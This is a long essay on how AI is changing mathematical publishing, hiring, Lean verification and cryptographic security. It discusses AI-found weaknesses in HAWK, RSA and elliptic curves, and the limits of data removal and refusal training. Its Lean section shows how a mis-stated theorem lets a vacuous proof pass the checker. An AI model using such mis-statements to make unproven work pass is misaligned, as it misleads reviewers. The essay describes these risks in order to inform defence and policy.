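| An author explains the paper in a 20–30 minute video | Withdrawal if there is no video, and possibly rejection if the talk is poor | Several hours' work, and a disadvantage for people who are not native speakers of English |
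| Authors disclose substantive AI use | Little, unless someone finds out | A paragraph of text, and perhaps a prejudiced reviewer |

STOC's call for papers lets authors ask the chair for an exception to any rule. STOC also told authors to post their papers on arXiv. arXiv then limited each person to two submissions a month, which would have been a problem for anyone with five papers due on 2 November. The organisers now post the papers themselves.

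The video rule is unusual because it tests whether an author understands the paper, however they produced it. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* allow AI help with the slides and editing, but a listed author must appear on screen and give the talk. Reviewers do not have to watch the video, but they may reject a paper for a poor talk without considering the paper's technical merits. Fortnow thinks that generating a whole video with AI would be prohibitively expensive for now, and that reviewers would probably notice an AI-written script. Some authors may have a model explain the proof until they can present it well, which would not be cheating because they would then understand it.

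In November STOC listed 1,665 submissions, about twice as many as a year earlier and slightly more than the organisers' upper estimate. Some may have dropped out on 16 November, when the videos were due. The rules may well have kept the number down, but the limit of five restrains only prolific authors and would not stop a thousand newcomers from sending one paper each.

At three reviews per paper, each committee member would also be responsible for about 50 reviews, up from 24, before passing any to outside reviewers. Watching every video once would take the committee 555 to 830 hours, or roughly six to eight hours per member.

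### Limits at arXiv and rules in journals

arXiv could hardly ask for videos, because it receives more papers in two days than STOC does in a year. It relies on volunteer moderators, who check that a paper is of scholarly interest but do not referee its proofs. In *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, Boboris (2026) explained on arXiv's behalf that moderators used to restrain the few people who submitted far more than anyone could normally write. AI has made it unclear what a normal rate is. In September 2026 arXiv received 40,363 papers, twice as many as two years earlier, and they led to almost 9,000 requests for support. From 1 October it therefore limited everyone to two submissions a month, as a stopgap while it improves its tools.

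Gault (2026) quotes Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, as saying that a relatively small proportion of authors send many poor papers and can delay everyone else's by days or weeks. arXiv had already tightened its rules twice that year. In January it began requiring new authors to get an endorsement from an established author; previously, an academic email address had been enough. In May it announced one-year bans for people who submit careless AI-written work. It still permits AI as a research tool if authors disclose it.

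A ban from arXiv is a serious penalty for a mathematician whose colleagues look there for new work. It matters much less to an anonymous user with no career to protect, although the endorsement rule makes it harder for that person to return under another name.

Most mathematicians will rarely notice the monthly limit, since few write more than two papers in a month. But a student who wants to post three thesis chapters at once will have to wait, and theHigherGeometer points out that rejected papers count towards the limit. Papers that a coauthor submits do not count. telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to get round the rule by taking turns to submit, and a team of ten could post twenty papers a month this way.

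Avasthi (2026) objects to the principle. In her view, arXiv has limited the amount of science that can appear each month to what its volunteers have time to handle. People working with AI can now get from a question to a result in days, and she regards the work as human science as long as people choose the questions and judge the results. This is a fair complaint on behalf of someone who produces many good papers, but it does not solve the moderators' problem, because they have to open a paper to find out whether it is bad.

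Submissions to arXiv have kept growing despite the limit. Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reports that arXiv received a record 42,152 papers in October, 4% more than in September. The number might have risen faster without the limit, but a limit per person cannot cap the total. About 21,000 people submitting two papers each would match October's number.

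Journals mostly regulate authorship and disclosure. In 2023 the Committee on Publication Ethics, whose guidance many journals follow, said that an AI tool cannot be an author because it cannot take responsibility for the work, and that authors should disclose how they used such tools. Theory conferences have similar rules, and ITCS, one of the two whose submissions had jumped, restricts authorship to humans. Honest authors can follow these rules with very little effort. A violator risks retraction only if someone discovers the violation, and detectors cannot reliably establish that one occurred.

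Fortnow would require a statement on AI use in every paper, even if it says only that the authors used none. STOC's organisers now suggest the same. If the statement were mandatory, an author who wanted to hide AI use would have to lie, and an editor who later found out would have clear grounds to act.

### Hiring and credit

In *The New Hiring/Job Search Meta*, Huiberts argues that European institutions have already found an alternative to counting papers. On hiring committees where she has served, applicants attached three papers to a CV and a research statement, and the committee judged their past work by those three. The UK's national evaluation of universities and the main German and Dutch funders also consider only a few publications, while the European Research Council considers up to ten. However, only one or two of the many jobs she has applied for used this approach.

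American theorists have proposed something similar. Fortnow's November post *How Will We Judge?* describes a group of faculty who urged hiring committees to consider at most three works a candidate has produced since July 2026, plus any earlier ones. They also want committees to test how well candidates understand those works.

Nobody can break this kind of limit, because a fourth paper does not count. Someone who has a model write fifty papers gains nothing from forty-seven of them. Among honest applicants, the limit hurts those who have steadily produced many useful but modest results. Committees also have to read the papers instead of counting them. With 200 applicants submitting 600 papers, a committee would probably closely read only the shortlisted applicants' papers.

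In *Dear conferences, journals, and hiring committees*, Harlev (2026), a doctoral student at Cornell, calls for such changes to be made immediately. He asks departments to use this year's job advertisements to name the activities they expect to remain valuable, and then to give those activities real weight. He thinks small journals and conferences could lead because they can change quickly. His urgency is reasonable, since students are already choosing what to work on for the next several years.

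The broadest proposals came from 32 mathematicians who met at Harvard's Center of Mathematical Sciences and Applications (CMSA) on 22 and 23 October. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) recommends moving away from giving the most credit to whoever first proves a result, particularly when an AI tool can find the argument with little work. It also recommends that departments reward people who ask good questions, maintain shared projects, formalize proofs or turn a verified AI-made proof into readable mathematics. It suggests that job applicants might submit explanatory videos or examples of writing for different audiences.

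Two of the recommendations would protect people whose problems an AI system solves first. Departments would give credit for independent proofs and meaningful partial progress, even when they overlap with AI-generated work. Departments might also accept research statements that omit future plans, which should reassure candidates who fear that a reader will give their best idea to a model.

Under these recommendations, publishing a proof without explaining it would earn less credit than before. This matters to someone who wants an academic job but hardly at all to a hobbyist. Honest mathematicians who prove difficult theorems but explain them badly would lose ground to better communicators. The summit's participants acknowledge that the changes may also temporarily increase the burden on faculty.

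Committees will often find it hard to tell which results an AI tool could have found easily. They could give the problem to a public model, but a model that succeeds may have read the candidate's own paper. Written explanations are also weak evidence, since a model can produce them too. Committees will probably have to learn most from conversation, by asking candidates why a lemma is necessary or what would happen if they dropped an assumption.

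### What Lean checks

An interview shows whether a person understands a proof, but not whether the proof is correct. Lean can check that. Here is a small theorem, which says that for every natural number n there is a larger even number:

```lean
theorem larger_even (n : ℕ) :
    ∃ m : ℕ, n < m ∧ m % 2 = 0 :=
  ⟨2 * n + 2, by omega, by omega⟩
```

The first two lines are the statement. The symbol ∃ means "there exists", ∧ means "and", and m % 2 is the remainder on dividing m by 2. The proof comes after the sign := and begins by giving a suitable m, 2n + 2. It then has to show that n is less than 2n + 2 and that 2n + 2 leaves no remainder when divided by 2. The command `omega` searches for proofs of simple facts about whole numbers. Nobody has to trust this search, because Lean's kernel, a small program at its core, checks whatever proof `omega` finds.

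If the author had offered 2n instead, Lean would have rejected the proof because 2n is not larger than n when n = 0, although it is in every other case. People easily overlook such exceptions. The kernel checks a proof with millions of lines in the same way.

The kernel can only compare the proof with the statement as someone wrote it, and that statement may not be what the author intended. The twin prime conjecture says that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by two, a question that number theorists have studied for well over a century. In Lean, one can express it by saying that for every n there is a larger p such that p and p + 2 are both prime:

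```lean
∃ p : ℕ, n < p ∧ Nat.Prime p ∧ Nat.Prime (p + 2)
```

If someone types an arrow, which means "implies", in place of the first ∧, the proof takes one line:

```lean
theorem twin_primes (n : ℕ) :
    ∃ p : ℕ, n < p → Nat.Prime p ∧ Nat.Prime (p + 2) :=
  ⟨0, fun h => absurd h (Nat.not_lt_zero n)⟩
```

The altered statement is that there is some p such that, if p is larger than n, then p and p + 2 are prime. The proof chooses p = 0, and its last line cites a library theorem that zero is never larger than a natural number. The condition therefore never applies, so the author doesn't have to prove anything about primes. Lean correctly accepts the proof, but it establishes nothing of interest about twin primes, even though the theorem is named `twin_primes`.

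An expert would notice this arrow quickly, but other mistakes are harder to see. In Lean, subtracting natural numbers never gives a result below zero, so 3 − 5 equals 0, and dividing by zero also gives 0. A statement written without accounting for these conventions can be false, or far easier to prove than its author intended. The mistake may also be in a definition several files away from the theorem. Topos Institute (2026) lists "Is the formalization the same?" first among four challenges for translating mathematics into formal language on a large scale.

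Such mistakes matter more when AI systems attempt long lists of problems, because the mis-stated ones are often the easiest. Suppose a list has 1,000 statements and 20 contain a slip that makes them easy to prove. A model that solves all 20, and 3% of the other 980, will produce about 49 proofs that Lean accepts. About 41% of those will prove the wrong theorem, although only 2% of the statements were wrong.

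### A separate file for the statement

AGMAI asks laboratories to provide a "challenge file" with each formal proof, for use with a program called comparator. The file contains the theorem's statement and the definitions it needs, but not the proof. Comparator, which comes from Lean's developers, checks that the full proof establishes exactly that statement and relies on no axioms, or unproved assumptions, beyond those that the person running the check has allowed.

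This lets people leave checking the proof to the computer and concentrate on a short file, such as the nine-line statement of OpenAI's October result on the zeta function. Comparator would also catch a definition that an author had quietly changed in a long proof.

Comparator would not catch the arrow in `twin_primes` if the challenge file contained the same arrow. AGMAI expects the laboratory to supply the file, so the laboratory could make the same mistake in both places and comparator would report success. Someone who knows both the subject and Lean therefore has to compare the challenge file with the theorem in the paper. That person should not be the one who prompted the model, who may want the result to be true and may not understand the field. For a journal article, an editor could ask one referee to make the comparison and sign a statement that the two versions agree.

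Agreeing on the statement before anyone has a proof is safer still. The 68 Erdős conjectures in Epoch AI's benchmark are already written in Lean, and whoever wrote them had no finished proof to protect. Anyone can attempt them with any model. Experts should still recheck a statement after someone proves it, because of the selection effect described above, but they would need to check only the solved problems, even if thousands of attempts had failed.

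The Harvard summit's participants recommend that formal proof supplement ordinary mathematical practice, with subject experts guiding how reusable libraries are built and maintained. Shared libraries make mis-stated theorems less likely. Thousands of theorems in Mathlib depend on its basic definitions, so a mistake in one of those definitions would probably have been noticed by now. A new definition that a model wrote for a single paper hasn't been tested in this way. At a symposium in May, Lean co-founder Leo de Moura also emphasised the need for human guidance, according to The Stanford Daily's *‘Like space aliens landing’*.

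Cheating is hard here, because an incomplete proof will publicly fail the check. But complying may take honest authors a lot of work. The unit distance proof, for example, took 1.2 million lines. AGMAI would therefore accept a formal proof that assumes standard results, if the laboratory discloses those assumptions.

### Help for reviewers

The most direct way to address the shortage of reviewers is to let AI do some of the work. In a trial for its 2026 conference, STOC offered authors an automated review before they submitted, and promised not to store the paper or train models on it. For 2027 it also allows reviewers to use language models. Posting every submission publicly makes this easier, since a reviewer who pastes a paper into a chatbot reveals nothing secret. Fortnow thinks AI systems have become much better at checking proofs when prompted well, so committee members could concentrate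 on whether a paper is interesting.

In *A track system for handling submissions to competitive TCS conferences*, Feige (2026) agrees that AI can make reviewing faster and better. He also observes that work done almost entirely by AI increasingly matches the quality of papers at major conferences, and proposes sorting submissions into tracks. Sorting them by the evidence an author offers, such as a formal proof or a live explanation, would avoid relying on the author's own account of how much AI they used.

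AI reviewing will help most with careless papers. GPT-6 Astra is already good enough at finding serious errors to send many bad papers back within minutes. But careful authors can use the same model before they submit and correct everything it finds. Human reviewers will then have to find the errors that the model missed.

### Results that nobody submits or understands

Submission rules apply only to work that is submitted. Anyone with a downloaded model can post a proof on GitHub, as OpenAI and Anthropic did with VP ≠ VNP. arXiv has no power to remove a proof from GitHub, even if it would refuse the paper.

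Mathematicians can still decide how much credit to give such results. The summit's participants suggest that a paper using a theorem should cite the references that help its readers most. Someone who wrote a clear account of an anonymous proof could earn citations that might otherwise go to the anonymous author. This doesn't require the author's cooperation, but it doesn't help a student who has spent three years on the problem and finds that a stranger has posted the answer online.

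Some of these proofs will be correct although nobody understands them. Lean could confirm such a proof without making anyone better able to use its ideas. One speaker at the May symposium said that people may soon outsource thinking, but that "you cannot outsource" understanding. The Harvard participants therefore suggest that members of large teams list who did what, as laboratory scientists do. If the roles are unclear, the authors should collectively understand the paper in detail and take responsibility for it, whatever Lean or an AI reviewer has confirmed.

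STOC's video rule goes further and excludes a proof that none of its authors can explain. A conference can reasonably do this, because it has a limited number of talks and the audience will ask questions. But mathematics as a whole would lose something if a correct proof of an important theorem had no recognised venue, and the person who found it might be tempted to pretend to understand it.

A repository for AI-generated results would give that person an honest option. The summit's participants recommend connected, curated repositories, and they include repositories for AI-generated results among the new formats that deserve credit. AGMAI says that letting readers comment on the papers would be particularly useful. It also encourages laboratories to deposit the model's first, unedited outputs and to add metadata linking each step in the prose to its formal counterpart. Both would help a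 mathematician who wants to make the proof readable.

The repository should also include the prompts. Readers could then see whether a person supplied the main idea or only asked for a proof, and could try the same prompts on a similar problem. Sharing them takes a few minutes. An author could invent prompts, but would have less reason to in a place that openly accepts machine-made work.

Such a repository could fill up with uninteresting results. Lean accepts proofs of 2 + 2 = 4 and of endless longer statements that are no more interesting, so a formal check cannot keep them out. The curators could accept only solutions to problems on an agreed list, but somebody would have to maintain the list, and theorems that answer questions nobody had thought to ask would be excluded. It might be better to accept everything that passes the check but show readers only the results that solve a listed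 problem or that a named mathematician has recommended.

### Which rules survive more papers

Limits on how many papers each person can submit will become less effective as capable models spread. They work well when a few people submit too much, which is how Dietterich describes arXiv's trouble. A cheap open-weight model as good as GPT-6 Astra would make it much more likely that a great many people each submit a little, which these limits handle badly. arXiv's endorsement rule should stay effective for longer, because every newcomer needs an established author to vouch for them.

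Ordinary refereeing is the most vulnerable to a rise in submissions, because each new paper needs hours of an expert's time and the number of experts grows slowly. STOC's videos help by shifting some of the work to authors, but only while AI-generated talks remain expensive to make or easy to recognise. Disclosure creates little work for anyone and is still worth having for honest authors, though it will not restrain dishonest ones.

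Limits on how many papers hiring committees consider should remain effective. A department that interviews five candidates about three papers each has fifteen papers to discuss, even if mathematicians post ten times as many that year. The same applies to grants and prizes. These limits affect only people who want something from a university or a funder, but those people probably write most of the papers that journals receive.

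Lean checks against an agreed statement should hold up nearly as well, because computers can reject the failed attempts and experts need to look only at the successes. Editors could protect their referees by letting authors choose between explaining the proof in a live conversation and supplying a Lean proof of a statement that an independent expert has approved. Requiring Lean from everyone would be unfair to fields whose basic definitions nobody has formalized, and a mandatory conversation would exclude correct proofs that no one yet understands. An author who could offer neither could still post the argument in a repository, where others interested in the problem might take it up.

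## Mathematical results that carry security risks

Most theorems pose no security risk. If someone settles an Erdős problem with a downloaded model and ignores every request mathematicians have made, somebody may lose credit and the literature may become harder to follow. Results in cryptography can do more harm. Encryption and digital signatures are safe only while nobody knows a fast way to solve certain mathematical problems, so a new result can weaken systems that banks and browsers already use. AI models produced several such results in 2026, and the companies that found the most serious ones have kept the methods secret. Someone who found the same methods with an open-weight model could post them online immediately.

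### HAWK and the factoring records

HAWK is a method for making digital signatures, which show that a message or software update comes from the sender it names. Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) reports that an international team designed it to withstand quantum computers. It was a candidate for a US standard and had survived two years of expert review. In July, Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model not on general release, found a weakness in HAWK's mathematics. The Quantum Insider's *AI Finds New Weaknesses in Cryptographic Algorithms, Anthropic Says* (2026) reports that the work took about 60 hours and roughly $100,000 of computing. The people involved mostly managed the project and checked computations.

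Cryptographers measure security in bits. A scheme has b bits of security if the best known attack needs about 2^b operations. The weakness roughly halves HAWK's figure. For the smallest test version, Birch (2026), in *AI and Crypto, Friends and Foes*, gives a fall from 64 bits to 38, which reduces the attacker's work by a factor of

2^64 ÷ 2^38 = 2^26 ≈ 67 million

That is the difference between an impractical attack and one that takes a few hours on a single server. HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026). Nobody had deployed HAWK, so the discovery harmed no users. Standards bodies review candidates at length to find such weaknesses, and researchers had already broken an earlier candidate in about an hour on a laptop. Claude also found a faster attack on a shortened version of AES, the most widely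 used cipher for encrypting data. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) notes that neither result affects systems in use.

September's results concerned RSA, an older system that is still common. RSA is secure only if nobody can recover two large primes from their product. The public factoring record had been 829 bits since February 2020. On 3 September Eric Lu, of the AI company Cognition, factored an 862-bit number with the company's coding agent, Devin. Sixteen days later Stephen Weis of Anthropic reached 896 bits with Claude. PostQuantum.com reports that the agents adapted existing open-source software to graphics processors and ran it on idle machines. The records therefore came from better engineering and apparently needed no new mathematics.

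The blog post *New RSA number factored* estimates that an 862-bit key has 74 bits of security. The standard formula for such estimates gives about 75 bits for an 896-bit key, 80 for a 1024-bit key and 110 for a 2048-bit key. Breaking a 1024-bit key would then take about 30 times as much work as the second record, at 896 bits. Weis said that many organisations with large numbers of graphics processors could now do this. A 2048-bit key would take tens of billions of times as much work as the second record, so these records do not threaten it.

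### The announcements of December

By late November, rumours were spreading that an AI laboratory had broken RSA. Tangermann (2026) reported in *Rumors of an Apocalyptic Cryptography Vulnerability at a Top AI Lab* that Germany's cybersecurity agency was examining a claim about 2048-bit keys. On 30 November, Anthropic published four papers on lattices, the regular grids of points that the newest encryption standards depend on. One paper described better ways for a future quantum computer to attack those standards, and the other three supported their security. In *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*, Martin (2026) found no immediate danger in any of the papers.

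More serious news, about different findings, came two days later. The NSA, America's code-breaking agency, and two other federal bodies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptography currently in use". The agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat, but on the same day the NSA told operators of classified systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, which relies on problems that should be hard even for a quantum computer. Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and four other companies backed a faster move, according to Paoletto's *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*.

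On 3 December the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2026), which sets America's civilian standards, issued a short statement. According to the summary in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026), NIST remained confident in its post-quantum standards and promised a faster timetable for retiring older ones, but did not name any weakened algorithms. On 5 December Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that each had found weaknesses while testing unreleased models. They said they had reported the weaknesses to the US government and would not publish their methods or the exact dates.

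Officials never named the affected algorithms, but experts guessed within hours. *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (Valsorda, 2026) compared the new advice with the NSA's usual recommendations and concluded that 256-bit elliptic curves, which secure much of the web, were probably broken or much weaker than believed. The New York Times later reported that elliptic curves were affected. Anthropic had known about the finding since at least October and OpenAI replicated it in November, according to *AI Labs Have Reportedly Made a Breakthrough That Threatens Today’s Encryption* (Tangermann, 2026), which relays the Times report.

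It is unclear how serious the weakness is. Cryptographers call a scheme broken when any attack clearly beats the security level its designers claimed, even if the attack is not yet practical. The official assessment is consistent with an impractical attack of this kind.

### What coordinated disclosure assumes

People who find security flaws in software usually follow a procedure called coordinated disclosure. They privately tell the software's maintainer, agree with the maintainer on a period for repairs, often about 90 days, and publish the details when it ends. Without a deadline, the maintainer might never fix the flaw. Publication lets other people check the repair and learn from the mistake.

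This works if the finder recognises that the flaw is dangerous, knows whom to tell and would rather have credit than the money an attacker would pay. It also requires a maintainer who can fix the flaw before someone else finds it.

A weakness in mathematics makes the last condition hard to meet even when the finder behaves perfectly. Elliptic curves have no maintainer who can issue a patch, so they have to be replaced in browsers, phones, bank servers and car keys, which no one can do in 90 days. Anthropic and OpenAI privately notified a government and then helped it warn everyone, but they set no date for publishing the methods, so outsiders cannot check how serious the weakness is.

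Reporting a flaw to the NSA is also awkward, because the agency breaks foreign codes as well as protecting American ones. Soghoian points out that the US government's process for deciding whether to reveal flaws it knows about favors secrecy and probably does not cover attacks on the mathematics. Someone who finds a flaw and wants it fixed quickly might do better to tell NIST and several independent cryptographers as well. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, whose 21 members come from universities such as MIT and Stanford, assessed Anthropic's lattice papers and could perhaps take on this work.

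Credit is easier to protect. Whoever discovers a result can run the finished paper through a hash function, which turns any file into a short code, and post only the code. When the paper appears months later, anyone can recompute the code and confirm that the discoverer had the same text on the earlier date. AGMAI wants laboratories to publish their prompts and reasoning, but for an attack on cryptography in use, these would be instructions for carrying it out. Mathematicians should make an explicit exception for such attacks and accept the code in the meantime.

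### When the finder answers to no laboratory

A person who uses a downloaded model to find a weakness may have none of the security staff, lawyers and government contacts that Anthropic's researchers had. A number theorist might not realise that a faster method for some calculation matters outside the field. She would post it on arXiv, as mathematicians ordinarily do, and arXiv's moderators do not check papers for security risks.

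Someone who does understand the result has a financial motive to exploit it rather than publish it. Elliptic-curve cryptography protects cryptocurrency wallets, so a thief could earn far more from a practical attack than a mathematician could from a paper. Nobody would notice the work if the thief ran the model on a private machine.

Rumours add to the danger because it is much more sensible to spend $100,000 looking for a solution when a group knows that one exists. A rumour prompted OpenAI's Navier–Stokes effort. Similarly, every capable group in the world learned from the December announcements that a weakness existed, and from Valsorda's reading roughly where it was.

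These worries depend on an open-weight model being good enough, and current ones probably are not. One of Reuters' sources cited estimates that Chinese models trail American ones by 90 days, though the lag in research mathematics looks more like seven months or longer. Counting from October, an open-weight model of similar ability would arrive in January 2027 by the first figure and in May by the second. The true dates may be later, because unreleased models made the discovery. Even then, somebody would have to look in the right place. Still, less than a year of exclusive knowledge is a reasonable guess for defenders to plan around.

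### What a developer can remove before release

Developers of open-weight models have their best chance to limit misuse before they publish the weights. Moonshot AI tried to do so with Kimi K3.1 Pro by removing material about cyberattacks from the training data. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), the model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%, which was still above its predecessor's 33%.

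Without the removal, K3.1 Pro would have gained 57.5 points over its predecessor. The removal reduced that gain by 9.5 points, or about a sixth. It also doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, which is a real benefit if those tasks were the most dangerous ones. Still, most of the improvement remained, probably because finding a flaw in a program takes much the same skill as writing or repairing one. People who hold the weights can also train the model on the removed material.

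Mathematical ability would be harder to separate. If a developer left out papers on attacking ciphers, the model would know fewer published attacks. But HAWK's weakness was new, so Claude could not have learned it from a paper. Mathematicians also want a model to know the underlying subjects, and one that knew nothing about elliptic curves or lattices would be a poor assistant in number theory. Elliptic curves are central to the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that Claude formalized, and lattices are closely related to the sphere-packing problem among OpenAI's August results.

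Training a model to refuse requests about cryptography has a similar defect, since many of the relevant questions look like ordinary number theory. A filter strict enough to catch most dangerous requests would also block honest mathematicians. Developers could at least measure the trade-off on small models by training one with a branch of mathematics and one without it, then comparing how well each proves theorems and attacks deliberately weakened ciphers. Moonshot's result gives some reason to expect that leaving out the branch would weaken both abilities.

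Testing before release seems more promising than removal. Moonshot could spend several weeks using its next model to look for weaknesses in cryptography now in use, report any it found, and delay releasing the weights while the most exposed users fixed their systems. It would probably have to tell the Chinese authorities first, as the American companies told theirs, and the Chinese authorities would have the same mixed motives as the NSA. Even so, Moonshot can only get a head start on finding weaknesses before it releases the weights, because afterwards anyone can use the model to look for them.

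This conflicts with AGMAI's request that laboratories stop testing advanced problems on proprietary models. AGMAI was thinking of famous open problems, which a laboratory loses little by leaving to others. But a laboratory that did not test its models on cryptography would learn what they can do only when its customers did.

### How closed laboratories limit access

Anthropic and OpenAI have restricted who can see the December findings and tightened security around their most capable models. They are also adding safeguards to their commercial and internal models to keep the models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

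The US government may restrict AI-based cryptography research. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have paused such research at the NSA's request, according to a Reuters report in Geo News, *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). The NSA is considering whether to require security clearances for sensitive work, limit what customers can do and see significant findings first. Reuters could not establish whether these measures would be binding or who would enforce them. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the government should make such decisions.

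Clearances would exclude many of the people best able to judge the results. AI companies employ cryptographers from around the world, and one of Reuters' sources said some could lose access to their own work if the government classified it. Soghoian predicted the effort would fail because foreign companies would do the research anyway. "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math," he told Reuters. The American government tried to control encryption software in the 1990s and failed, and software was easier to define than a line of mathematical reasoning.

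His prediction is too strong if the aim is only to gain a few months, because a pause delays publication by the three companies most likely to find something. But it also stops them from looking for weaknesses in the replacements, and Anthropic had already lost nearly two months of work to it by early December. None of the proposed rules would affect a downloaded copy of Kimi K3.1 Pro.

### Wide access or a head start

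NVIDIA argues in its open letter that wide access helps defenders, which is a familiar argument in cryptography. Cryptographers trust a cipher only after many people have publicly failed to break it, and Anthropic and OpenAI make the same point in their joint statement. HAWK supports the argument well. If only a few cleared researchers had been allowed to use such a model on new designs, HAWK might have become a standard, and somebody else might have found its weakness after millions of devices relied on it.

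Software companies can often fix an ordinary bug within days of learning about it, so wide access to a good bug-finder may help them more than their attackers. Weaknesses in cryptography already in use are harder to fix, because defenders have to replace the weakened algorithm everywhere, while an attacker needs only one method. Replacing an encryption standard takes years, and until that is done, each additional person who knows the method mostly adds risk.

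Different rules therefore make sense for the two cases. Researchers anywhere should be free to use the best available models against proposed schemes and the new post-quantum standards, and to publish what they find. Laboratories should withhold working methods against older schemes for a limited time and have independent experts check the claims. The boundary will shift, because the new standards will soon be in wide use too. A delay without an end date would let the companies and the NSA keep an advantage over everyone else indefinitely.

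### Replacing vulnerable cryptography early

A head start is useful only if defenders use it, and for encrypted data it may already be too late. The NSA warns that adversaries are collecting encrypted information now in order to read it once they can. The mathematician Michele Mosca put the problem as an inequality. An organisation is in trouble if

x + y > z

where x is the number of years its data must stay secret, y is the number of years it needs to replace its cryptography, and z is the number of years until an attacker has a working method. A hospital that must protect records for ten years and needs three to replace its systems is exposed if a method arrives within 13 years. If z could be less than one, as the December findings suggest for some systems, almost everybody with long-lived secrets is exposed.

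An attacker who breaks a signature scheme cannot go back and forge last year's software update, so replacing the scheme before the method spreads prevents the harm completely. Valsorda recommends starting with the encryption of data in transit, because traffic that has already been recorded cannot be protected later, but thinks that signatures have now become urgent too.

In June, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026) gave federal agencies until 2030 or 2031 to move their most valuable systems, depending on the use. Anthropic and OpenAI had also planned to take several years but now intend to finish in the first half of 2027. If an open-weight model might rediscover the weakness in 2027, the government's deadlines are years too late, while the companies' new schedule is about right.

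Soghoian expects a rushed replacement of cryptography to take some important systems down. He compares the task to the repairs before the year 2000, except that this time organisations have not had years to plan and test. Some devices cannot be updated because the check on their basic software is built into the hardware, so the NSA tells buyers to insist on quantum-resistant checks when buying equipment. Ordinary users have much less to do. Hoffman-Andrews and Portnoy (2026), in *What This Week's Cryptography News Means for You*, advise them to keep their software up to date.

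The replacements could also turn out to be weak, since AI models are now searching for flaws in lattice-based cryptography. Otto (2026) concludes in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* that organisations should be able to change algorithms quickly and should not rely on any single one. To do this, they need a list of where they use cryptography, and devices with enough spare memory and processing power to run a different algorithm. With these, they can respond to a new weakness within weeks, even if they first learn of it from an anonymous post by someone with a downloaded model.

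## Open models run by and for researchers

Outside cryptography, many mathematicians worry less about capable models spreading than about a few companies keeping them to themselves. Hammersley observes in *Frontier models, transparency and trust* that only a few researchers can use the best models along with the necessary tools and computing, and that these researchers often work for the companies that built the models. AGMAI wants everyone to have the same access while understanding develops, according to an October statement that theHigherGeometer quoted. Several mathematicians have proposed that their community build and govern its own open models. An institution offering such a model could ask its users to follow mathematicians' norms in return. These plans are at an early stage, and the best-known publicly funded model is still much weaker than its commercial rivals.

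### What a rerun can show

A reader or Lean can check a proof directly, without rerunning the model that found it. Rerunning the model helps to test claims about how it found the proof, such as that it needed no hints or that it usually succeeds. Readers can rerun a closed model only while the company still offers the same version. An author who uses an open-weight model can name the exact file, and anyone who keeps a copy can run it again in ten years.

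The reader will probably not get the same text, however. A model normally picks each token partly at random. The author can publish the seed, the number from which the software generates its random choices, but small differences in arithmetic remain. Computers round their results, so (a + b) + c can differ slightly from a + (b + c). Graphics processors may add numbers in a different order when the hardware or the number of simultaneous requests changes. A tiny difference can change which of two almost equally likely tokens the model picks, and the two runs then diverge.

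A rerun therefore tests the model's success rate. If the model proves the theorem in a share p of its attempts, the chance of at least one success in n reruns is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If each run has a 5% chance of producing a proof, twenty reruns would produce at least one proof only 64% of the time, and the reader would need 59 reruns for a 95% chance. A few failed reruns are therefore weak evidence against the author. If each rerun were as long as Claude's second attempt at the Riemann hypothesis, 59 of them would use 1.8 billion tokens, which few sceptics could afford.

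Weights also reveal little about a model's training data. According to *Apertus*, an announcement on the Open Source Initiative's forum, the developers of the Swiss model Apertus published its datasets, training code and intermediate checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training) as well as its weights. To test whether the model could prove a theorem without a particular paper, a mathematician could use a checkpoint saved before the model was trained on that paper.

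*Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) adds that publishing weights does not determine who governs the data, computing and documentation behind them. Anyone can download Moonshot's Kimi models, but Moonshot alone decides what the next one learns.

### Proposals for a shared model

Before most of the year's famous proofs appeared, the organisers of the 2025 Leiden conference already wanted to change this. *Shaping the Future of Mathematics in the Age of AI* (Commelin, Jamnik and colleagues, 2026) called in March for academic infrastructure with open-source code, transparent decisions and community oversight, so that mathematicians would depend less on any single company and know more about costs, training data and environmental impact. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* then asked governments to fund public computing at university, national and international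 levels. Its examples range from basic services for online collaboration to computer clusters for machine learning.

*On AI and Progress in Mathematics* (Runge, 2026) describes a much more ambitious project, the Mathematical Universal Machine, which would combine a language model with Lean, other software and a database of known mathematics. A laboratory within UNESCO, or in partnership with it, would maintain the machine. Mathematicians would govern it through an organisation such as the International Mathematical Union, and states, universities and philanthropic institutions would fund it. The weights would be open, every user would get the same computing budget, and independent assessors would report on the machine's energy use every year.

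Once a year the laboratory would train the model on new publications and eligible preprints. Runge would also use these updates to measure progress. For a machine M, a theorem T and a computing budget B, he defines

p_M(T | B) = the probability that M proves T within budget B

The machine's horizon is the set of theorems that it can prove with at least some chosen probability p:

H_M(B; p) = { T : p_M(T | B) ≥ p }

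An author gets credit if their paper lets the machine prove more theorems or prove them with less computation. Suppose a modest lemma raises the machine's success rate on a group of theorems from 2% to 10%. The average number of attempts per proof falls from 50 to 10, and the lemma's author would be rewarded for work that might have attracted few citations.

This would be hard to measure. The laboratory would need test theorems that were not in the model's training data, but the annual update is meant to train the model on everything published. To isolate one paper's effect, the laboratory would have to train the model with and without that paper, and at July's rate mathematicians post more than 75,000 papers a year. A beautiful explanation that helped only human readers would score zero, which is one reason Runge wants the measure to complement peer review. He calls his vision speculative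 and gives no budget for it.

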